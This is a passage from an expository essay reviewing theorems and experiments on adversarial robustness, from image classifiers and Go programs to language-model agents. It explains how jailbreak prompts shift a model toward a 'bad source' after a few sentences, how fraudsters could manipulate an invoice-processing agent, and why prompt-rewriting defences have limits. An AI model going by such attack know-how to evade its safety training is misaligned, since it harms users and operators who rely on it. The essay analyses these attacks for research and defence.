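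Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain the weakness of robustly trained networks better than concentration does, but one of their experiments limits how much such images can explain. When they let a network abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The maximum possible was 60.7%, so the network had been failing on most of those images under attack. But it still failed on about 40% of the rest.

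### Enlarged digits and real high-resolution images

If the density ceiling of a class stayed the same as its images grew, the cube theorem would imply that larger images are easier to attack relative to their size. Shafahi and colleagues used a thought experiment to show that the ceiling can change. They imagined replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which makes the image 56 by 56 and raises its dimension from 784 to 3,136.

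They proved that if every classifier of the original digits can be fooled with a certain probability by a change of Euclidean length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits can be fooled with at least that probability by a change of length 2ε, and vice versa. Any classifier of large digits can be used on small ones by enlarging them first. By assumption, some change of length ε fools this combination. Enlarging the changed digit turns each changed pixel into four copies, which doubles the length of the change to 2ε. Conversely, any classifier of small digits can be used on large images by averaging each block of four pixels. Some change of length 2ε fools this combination, and averaging shrinks that change to at most ε. Since the distances between images also double, the enlarged digits are exactly as hard to attack in relative terms. The four pixels in a block are always equal, so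 enlarged digits fill a vanishingly small part of the larger cube, and the rise in density cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals. This must be a fault of the training, because the theorem rules out a fundamental difference. When they trained the networks on attacked images, the change needed to fool them doubled with each doubling of the side length, as predicted. They also compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and has almost the same dimension. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

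But enlarging an image of a digit doesn't add detail the way a better camera does. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them. Their three datasets contain images of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, images of 30 dishes, and pictures made by 10 AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

First they estimated how much of the cube a class fills by measuring the smallest box around its images, aligned with their main directions of variation. They expressed the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the dimension. The volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ stayed constant, but λ also rose. For the seeds, its average went from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the larger size, n is 27,648 and the box fills about 10^(−35,000) of the cube. If the density is correspondingly high, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until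 the mean squared change per value reaches about 2.91/π, or 0.93. The largest possible value is 1, which requires turning every value from black to white or white to black. Actual attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

The exact volumes are uncertain. In two of the collections, each class had only a few hundred original images, so the researchers produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. More varied originals would probably give larger boxes, but the boxes would have to be thousands of orders of magnitude larger before the theorem implied anything about invisible changes.

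They then attacked 192 networks, with four designs, four defence settings and four resolutions for each collection. As resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. If only relative distance mattered, as with enlarged digits, this number would have stayed constant. If the necessary Euclidean distance had stayed constant instead, it would have fallen by a factor of 39, the ratio of the two dimensions. Higher resolution therefore made these networks easier to fool, even though the concentration theorems no longer apply here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data and their geometry or the design of neural networks.

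### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the question from the other side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier withstands every Euclidean change of up to ε on all but a share δ of inputs. Then for at least one class there is a set that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability but has a volume of at most

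C × e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. If all classes are equally common, something similar holds for each of them.

The proof relies on the fact that little of a high-dimensional region's volume lies far from its edge. An input is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region with its label. Removing the outer 1% of the radius of a three-dimensional ball removes 3% of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, doing the same leaves 0.99^3,072 of the volume, about four parts in 100 trillion. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a result about the volumes of high-dimensional sets, implies that no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share. The safe inputs therefore fit into a tiny volume, even though they make up nearly all of the class.

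This condition is easy to meet. Pal and colleagues assume that the data stay at least ε from the edge of the ball, and the region that satisfies this assumption already has at most e^(−nε) of the ball's volume. The small boxes of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are therefore compatible with robust classification, but they are only weak evidence for it. Two classes could also occupy the same tiny set, and then no classifier could tell them apart.

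For the converse, Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and the other classes' sets, when widened by 2ε, must together cover at most γ of the class's probability. Some classifier then withstands changes of up to ε on all but δ + γ of inputs. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap.

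They also construct data on a sphere for which Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing, because the density of one class has no upper limit. All of class 1 lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P, with every distance between 0 and 0.1 equally likely, so its points are packed more and more tightly toward P. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 0.1 of P is always right. A change of 0.01 can fool it on only a tenth of class 1 and, in high dimensions, on practically none of class 2, since nearly all of class 2 is far from P.

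*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the classes of real images are separated by measuring the per-coordinate distance from each image in four sets to the nearest training image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255 (0.031). In MNIST it was 0.737, against a limit of 0.1. In a set of house-number photographs it was 0.094, about three times the 0.031 limit, after the researchers excluded three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. The fourth set, larger ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories, also needed a few such exclusions.

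"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after a change of size up to r. This classifier picks the class with the member closest to the input. An input starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others.

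But the theorem is about all possible images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the distances were measured only between samples. In high dimensions, sampled images from different classes can be far apart even when some possible images from those classes are nearly identical. Suppose images have 3,072 independent values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends on whether their average is above 0.5. Any two of 50,000 such images will almost certainly differ by more than 0.8 in at least one value, so the classes look even better separated than those of CIFAR-10. Yet changing every value by 8/255 is enough to alter the correct label of practically every image. We should therefore expect large distances between sampled images whether or not a robust classifier exists. The measured distances do rule out one simple explanation for the weakness of trained networks, that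 the datasets are full of nearly identical images with different labels.

### Human vision as an existence proof

If invisible changes don't affect how people label photographs, the argument in the previous section implies that photographs can't meet the conditions of the theorems that cover perfect classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note that conclusive evidence that people resist adversarial examples would prove that robust machine vision is possible, but that nobody had thoroughly tested whether people do resist them.

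In one experiment, 38 people saw pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Some pictures contained changes of 32 brightness levels out of 255, designed to make ten neural networks choose the wrong category. The changes were visible but too small to alter what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. Control pictures contained the same kind of change turned upside down. The designed changes fooled two other networks, not used to create them, on 57% to 89% of pictures, while the upside-down changes affected fewer than 1.5%.

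The designed changes also increased people's errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimates the increase over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test that offered only wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. People chose the answer targeted by the change more often than they would have by chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

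Adversarial changes can affect people even when they have as long as they like to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the designed changes and 8.9% with the control, although part of that difference may be because the changes hid important details. They then ran three larger experiments, each with about 390 people and changes of only 2 to 16 levels. Participants looked at two altered versions of one picture, again with no time limit, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. They picked the same version as the networks roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one of the experiments, with changes of 2 levels, people followed the change on 52% of trials (chance is 50%), while a neural network that had not been used to create the changes followed them on 85.3%.

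These comparisons show that the changes influence human perception, but people had to choose between two versions of the same picture, so preferring one was not a mistake. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels.

Other studies used stranger images, including some that look like television static to people but that networks label confidently. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. The dispute over whether people and networks use the same features has little bearing on whether small changes to photographs can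 mislead people.

The existence proof remains incomplete because researchers designed all of these attacks on neural networks and then tried them on people. An attacker with a network's parameters can calculate which change will affect it most, but nobody can do that for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave two explanations open. Unhurried people may really be more robust, perhaps because the brain has feedback connections that the tested networks lack. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that nobody knows how to find. The tests are also partly circular, since what unhurried people say usually serves as the correct answer.

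### Which assumptions photographs meet

Photographs do not meet the assumptions the theorems depend on. Their pixels are not independent, the images are not spread evenly over a sphere or cube, and their classes are so dense that the cube theorem guarantees nothing for small changes. The weaker assumption of general concentration also fails in the image sets researchers have measured. Those images are small, however, and the estimates by Prescott and colleagues need a number of samples that grows slightly faster than the dimension, so estimating concentration for large photographs would require far bigger collections.

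The assumption of a smooth generator is harder to test. Calculations based on a generator apply to the pictures it produces, which may differ from real photographs. Human vision is evidence against the assumption, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged, but only if people are as robust as they appear.

For photographs, then, the first premise of the case against AI professionals lacks support. The networks are vulnerable to attack, but something other than the theorems must explain why, such as the amount of data and computation needed to learn a robust classifier.

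## Theorems and experiments on what robustness costs

If the geometric theorems do not explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool, something else must. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. A reasonable amount of data would do, but the computation is out of reach.
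4. Nobody has found the right method yet.

The geometric theorems support the first explanation. Under a second family of theorems, a robust classifier may exist, but it can be less accurate on ordinary inputs or need more training data, more computation or a bigger network.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1, and each input contains one strong clue and d weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak clue is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to the label times a small number, such as 3/√d.

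With 10,000 weak clues, that mean is 0.03 or −0.03, so the sign of a single clue matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues. An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can shift all the weak clues toward the wrong label, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong clue, so a classifier that used only that clue would be right 95% of the time either way.

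Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy on this task. Such a classifier errs on at most 1% of inputs, but the strong clue is misleading on 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak clues on at least four fifths of those misleading inputs. If an attacker takes an input where all the clues agree and reverses the weak ones, the result looks exactly like an input from the other class with a misleading strong clue. The classifier therefore follows the weak clues at least four fifths of the time here too, and is wrong when it does. Inputs where the clues agree make up 95% of the total, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right under attack, which is 19% of all inputs. The other 5% cannot raise that limit. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the same argument gives a limit of 76%.

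This trade-off is a property of the task, so more data can't remove it. But the task is unusual because its strong clue is sometimes wrong, and because the attack makes the wrong label the better guess for anyone who sees only the altered input. If photographs contain clues that are stable and always right, as human vision suggests, the theorem does not apply to them. Tsipras and colleagues point out that even then, networks might rely on weak clues and would lose accuracy if training stopped them.

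Networks trained to resist attacks are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 of them on CIFAR-10 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The most robust network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, which classifies 99.5% of images correctly.

### Training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a task in which each input is a fixed pattern plus random noise, and the two classes have opposite patterns. Suppose the pattern has 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner that has seen only one labelled example can use that example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. A new input from the same class then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard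 deviation of about 2,600, so the sign of the score is right more than 99.9% of the time.

But these weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who changes each value of the new input by 0.5 can shift the score by about 20,000, twice the amount needed. If the learner averages ten labelled examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the weights' average size falls to about 1.5. The same attack then shifts the score by about 7,500, and the classifier withstands it about 99% of the time.

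In the theorem, the noise grows with the number of dimensions d, but slowly enough that one training example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows in proportion to √d, and no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

Inputs whose values are all +1 or −1 are an exception. A classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is so much easier than CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network of the time could resist attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of the test images, as one would expect if it had trained on too few examples.

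### Computation

A requirement that grows like √d is hardly prohibitive. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for many kinds of task, if a robust classifier exists, a learner can find one from relatively few examples by testing every candidate against attacks. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2^1000 candidates, that logarithm is about 700, but testing them all would take about 10^301 trials.

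They then constructed a task in which a large class of methods can do no better than such hopeless searches. Its inputs look like random noise in almost every direction. The two classes lie far apart in a few hidden directions, so a classifier that used those directions would be robust. But the data there match the noise so closely in average, spread and many higher statistics that a learner needs exponentially many queries to find the right directions. A linear classifier that separates the classes is easy to learn, but small changes to the input fool it. The result covers methods that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

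Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened this result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their task, a robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The two papers prove that a robust classifier can exist and still take too much computation to learn, but they do not prove that this is true of recognising photographs.

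### Network size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that they partly memorise it. Let L be the most by which a model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs, where a typical input has a length of about 1. A model with a small L is smooth, and so resists small changes. If the model has p adjustable parameters and fits n examples in d dimensions, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, L must be at least

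√(nd/p).

Fitting n labels normally takes only about n parameters, but a model with that few has an L of at least √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

The proof uses concentration of measure in a new way. When inputs are concentrated, a smooth function gives almost the same output on nearly all of them. The probability that any one such function matches the noise in n labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which is the bound above.

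The figure of 154 million is not a prediction for CIFAR-10, because the bound also has constant factors. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of at most 1/512. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the required size grows than to how large any particular network must be. It also assumes concentrated inputs, which photographs don't seem to be, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extended the approach to data without this property.

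In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved the result mentioned earlier, that for any fixed network design, some tasks need a larger network to be solved both accurately and stably, even when the classes are well separated. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues describes a related result, in which a stable and an unstable network have the same design, perfect accuracy and almost identical parameters, so no one could tell them apart by testing on ordinary inputs. In both results the mathematicians choose the data to suit the design, so neither proves that a given network must fail on photographs.

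### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

The main practical defence, adversarial training, builds attacks into the training process. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training instead looks for the θ that minimises

the average over training images of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where L is now the loss, f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the changed image, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. In each round, a program searches for the change to each image that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. It can't find the exact maximum, so it usually takes ten small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, staying within the limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness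 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that this makes each round of training nine times as expensive.

If photographs met the conditions of the geometric existence theorems, this effort would raise robust accuracy only to a fixed ceiling, however many resources researchers used. If the obstacles are instead data, computation and network size, as in the theorems on the resources robustness requires, robust accuracy should keep rising as researchers add more of them, though each gain may require a larger increase than the last.

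So far, the record on CIFAR-10 looks more like the second prediction. In 2018, the best network withstood changes of up to 8/255 on 47% of test images. The best result rose to 66% in 2021 and 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The 75.28% at the top of Bunzel's comparison also dates from 2024. Progress seems to have slowed since then, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. The true gain since 2018 may be somewhat larger than these figures, because the tests have become harder. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, they re-tested at least 50 defences and found most of them over 10 percentage points less robust than reported.

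Ordinary accuracy rose over the same period, from 87% for the 2018 network to about 94% for the two best networks of 2024. Even if accuracy and robustness must eventually trade off on CIFAR-10, the 2018 network had not reached the point where improving one required reducing the other.

The price of this progress was high. Bartoldson and colleagues supplemented the 50,000 real training images with 300 million artificial ones and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of what it took to train Llama 7B, a language model from 2023. To predict what more spending would achieve, they trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

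loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations with current methods, a billion times as many as their best network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips.

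Bartoldson and colleagues then investigated why there should be a ceiling. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they got only about 64% right, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would label all the other altered images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Based on the three members' answers and those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly matched their labels. Some had become ambiguous, and others seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. Excluding those 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

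The exact number is weakly supported because it relies on three raters from the team itself, but the altered images confirm the earlier doubt about measuring distances between sampled images. A change of 8/255 can sometimes turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, even though the sampled images are much farther apart than that. Perfect robust accuracy on this test is therefore impossible, but this is harmless because a classifier that labels images as people do would also be marked wrong on such images. Most of the gap between 75% and 100% still comes from errors by the networks.

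### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go can be used to test the hopeful view that machines are easy to fool only because they aren't yet good enough at their tasks, since Go programs have been far better than the best human players for years. Go also separates the two families of theorems. It is a finite game, so there is a perfect strategy that no opponent can exploit, and the only difficulty is finding it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI explains that its researchers chose Go because they expected these programs, which learn by playing against an opponent and look ahead before each move, to be unusually hard to exploit.

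Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could run without seeing the parameters. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the entire ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The new attacker was otherwise a weak player, and human amateurs could beat it.

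KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions that arise in this attack. The original attacker stopped winning, but became dangerous again after it was trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table shows how often the attackers won. More search steps let a program look further ahead, and a few thousand per move already make KataGo much stronger than any human.

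| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on known attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Great skill at Go evidently did not make KataGo robust, and neither did looking further ahead, even when it took more than an hour over each move. These attacks differ from adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attacker steers the game into strange positions instead of slightly altering an ordinary one. That makes them more relevant to agents, which also take many steps while others influence what they see.

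The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training KataGo to resist any one known attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. So in Go, as in image recognition, defenders can gain some robustness, but attackers have so far kept ahead with less computation. The two attackers in the table that beat the nine-round version needed 26% and less than 5% of the computation used to train it.

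Even these percentages overstate the computing most attackers would need. Training the program that exploits the ring weakness took about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. But a Go expert on the team then learned the method from records of the program's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

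## Impossibility theorems for language models

The second premise of the case against AI professionals requires that the image theorems apply to text or that new theorems about language models replace them.

### Distance between texts

The distance between two images can be computed directly from their pixel values. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) pointed out that no measure is as obvious for words and sentences. The simplest option is to count the tokens that differ. By that count, "The goods have now arrived" and "The goods have not arrived" differ by only one token, the smallest possible difference, but they call for opposite decisions about payment. A careful paraphrase of the first sentence might share almost no tokens with it.

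Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why image researchers wanted to limit the distance between an altered image and the original. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right. The limit was a stand-in for the requirement that the picture still show a cat. Jailbreaks need no such limit, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt looked like. Attacks on the invoice agent don't need one either, because the fraudster writes the whole invoice and the company loses its money whether or not that invoice resembles a genuine one.

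The geometric theorems hardly matter when an attacker has this much freedom. They show that errors lie close to nearly every input, but an attacker who can send any text needs only one error, and every imperfect system has one. Closeness matters when someone will compare the altered document with the original. For example, a supplier who alters a contract that the customer's lawyers have already approved must keep the changes small.

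### A document of 10,000 tokens

The theorem for product distributions is the easiest of the image theorems to apply to text, because it measures distance by the number of changed coordinates, and a coordinate can be a token or a pixel value. Suppose that a document consists of 10,000 tokens, each drawn independently, and that an agent wrongly approves or rejects 1% of such documents. Let D be the smallest number of tokens that must be replaced to turn a given document into one the agent gets wrong.

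Replacing one token changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, one of the classical results behind the attacks in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, implies that a quantity with this property rarely strays far from its average. With n independent tokens, the probability that D is at least t below its average is at most

e^(−2t²/n),

and the same bound holds for being at least t above it. For n = 10,000, the bound reaches 1% when t is 151.7. Since D is zero for the 1% of documents that the agent already gets wrong, its average can be no more than 151.7. At most 1% of documents have a D that exceeds the average by another 151.7. So 99% of documents lie within about 303 token changes of an error.

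That is 3% of the document, and the same calculation gives 0.3% for a file of a million tokens. As on the sphere, greater accuracy helps only a little. If the agent erred on one document in a billion, 474 changes would still be enough to turn 99% of 10,000-token documents into ones it gets wrong.

But the tokens in real text are far from independent. After "payment is due within thirty", the next word is almost certainly "days", and language models can predict text only because of such regularities. This dependence can remove the guarantee completely. Suppose that 1% of a company's documents are in Finnish, the rest are in English, and the agent gets exactly the Finnish ones wrong. An English document would then be thousands of token changes from the nearest error. This could not happen with independent tokens, because nearly every long document would contain the same mixture of the two languages.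 Language plays the same role here as brightness did for photographs. The estimates of concentration described earlier all come from images, so concentration in text would have to be measured separately.

Even where the bound holds, the changes may alter what the document means. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error only if the agent is wrong about the changed document, so the guaranteed mistake is a real one. But the theorem does not ensure that the changed document still resembles the original to a reader. Replacing three hundred words could change the terms of a lease or make it unintelligible. An attacker can spread a change across a photograph so thinly that nobody sees it, but tokens are discrete, so a change to a document cannot be spread in the same way.

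An attacker also seldom controls everything an agent reads. The invoice agent's input includes its operator's instructions and the purchase order, which the fraudster cannot change. If the invoice makes up 500 of the 10,000 tokens, and the agent errs on 1% of invoices when the rest of the input is fixed, the fraudster may have to change about 68 of the invoice's tokens, or 14%.

### From one label to many actions

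A classifier produces one label, whereas an agent writes text and calls tools over many steps, and may respond differently to the same input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that robustness then involves comparing distributions of possible responses.

One way to return to a single label is to choose one unwanted event, such as a payment to an unapproved account, and call an input an error if that event is more likely than not to follow. The theorem for product distributions then applies, but only if the event already happens on some share of ordinary inputs. If the bank's software refuses all payments to unapproved accounts, the error set is empty, and no number of token changes can produce an error.

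The theorems do not describe long tasks, because they assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution and that an attacker then alters them. An agent's later inputs include its own earlier messages and the replies of tools it chose to call, so two agents given the same task will soon be reading different things. This gives companies little reassurance, because a longer task also gives outsiders more places to put text that the agent will read.

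The usual method of attacking image classifiers is much less effective on text, because a program can't adjust tokens little by little as it does pixel values. Rando and colleagues reported that people working by hand still found stronger attacks on language models than programs did. Attacks therefore take more work, but developers also lack a reliable way to find their models' weaknesses before attackers do.

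The image case applies directly to agents that read scanned documents or operate software by looking at the screen. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 values, the distance between two screenshots is easy to define, and an invisible change does not alter the correct action. In the linear example at the beginning, a chosen change to an input of this size would have about 2,500 times the effect of a random one. The measured weaknesses of image networks are therefore a reason for concern about such agents. The objections to the geometric theorems also apply, because screenshots consist largely of letters and areas of uniform colour, which makes them even less like random points in a cube than photographs are.

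### Behaviour that a prompt can bring out

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) analyse language models directly instead of adapting a theorem about images. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as honesty, and ask how far a prompt can lower the expected score of the model's next sentence.

Their theorem describes the model's text as a mixture of two sources. With a small probability α, the whole text comes from a bad source, and otherwise it comes from a good one:

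P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the bad and the good source. Each sentence of a text is evidence about which source it came from. When the model continues a text, its predictions take this evidence into account, because the probability of the next sentence depends on how well each source explains the sentences so far. The theorem assumes that the two sources differ enough for a typical sentence from the bad source to multiply the odds in that source's favour by at least e^β.

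Suppose that α is one in a million and β is 5, so that each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three of them, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the bad source, and after four they are about 485 to 1. From then on, the model behaves almost exactly as the bad source would. In general, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the expected score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that the bad source's expected score never exceeds. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad source rarer is a weak defence. If further training made α a million times smaller, the attacker in this example would need only about three more sentences.

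Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to some common precautions. If the operator generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best, the attacker needs another log(1,000)/β sentences, or 1.4 in the example. If the operator puts fixed instructions before the user's prompt, the prompt length that guarantees the attacker's success grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. The last two extensions need further assumptions about how much the two sources can differ.

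Wolf and colleagues also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat, Meta's 2023 model. Nobody can extract a bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to show an unwanted behaviour and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted, and a standard protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to trigger with a prompt.

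The slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* conclude that a model with fixed parameters "can always be misaligned" by a long enough prompt. The theorem itself is narrower. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem also requires the bad component of the mixture to stay bad after every possible prompt.

Two imaginary invoice agents show when the theorem applies. Both make a fraudulent payment on one invoice in a million. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving like a corrupt clerk for the whole text. Records typical of a corrupt clerk make this behaviour more likely, so the theorem applies and a prompt of a few sentences is enough to trigger it. The second agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a bad payment on each invoice, and no prompt can raise that chance, even though it is above zero.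 The theorem doesn't apply, because this agent makes n bad payments in a row with probability 10^(−6n), which falls toward zero as n grows. If its mixture included a source that always paid fraudulently, that probability could never fall below the source's weight α.

Tests on single invoices could not tell these agents apart. Whether the theorem covers a real model therefore depends on how the model's mistakes cluster, which cannot be worked out from its average error rate. The experiment suggests that Llama 2 was more like the first agent for the behaviours tested. A model that had learned to disregard bad examples, or to return to good behaviour after them, would be less like that agent. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes in the model's internal calculations while it runs, and Wolf and colleagues recommend research on methods for intervening in this way.

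*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and proves that the shift in tasks a model can safely withstand grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is a measure of the model's capacity. A model with four times the capacity could therefore withstand about twice the shift. But the proof covers only a single simplified layer that fits straight-line relationships between numbers. Like the geometric theorems, it has little bearing on an agent that someone is trying to deceive.

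### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

Some defences leave the model alone and put a program in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published in April, proved a limit on such programs. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to prompt x departs from acceptable behaviour, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A rewriter D turns each prompt x into another prompt D(x). The theorem says that D cannot have all of these properties:

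- It is continuous, so that very similar prompts get very similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every response safe, so that f(D(x)) is below τ for every x.

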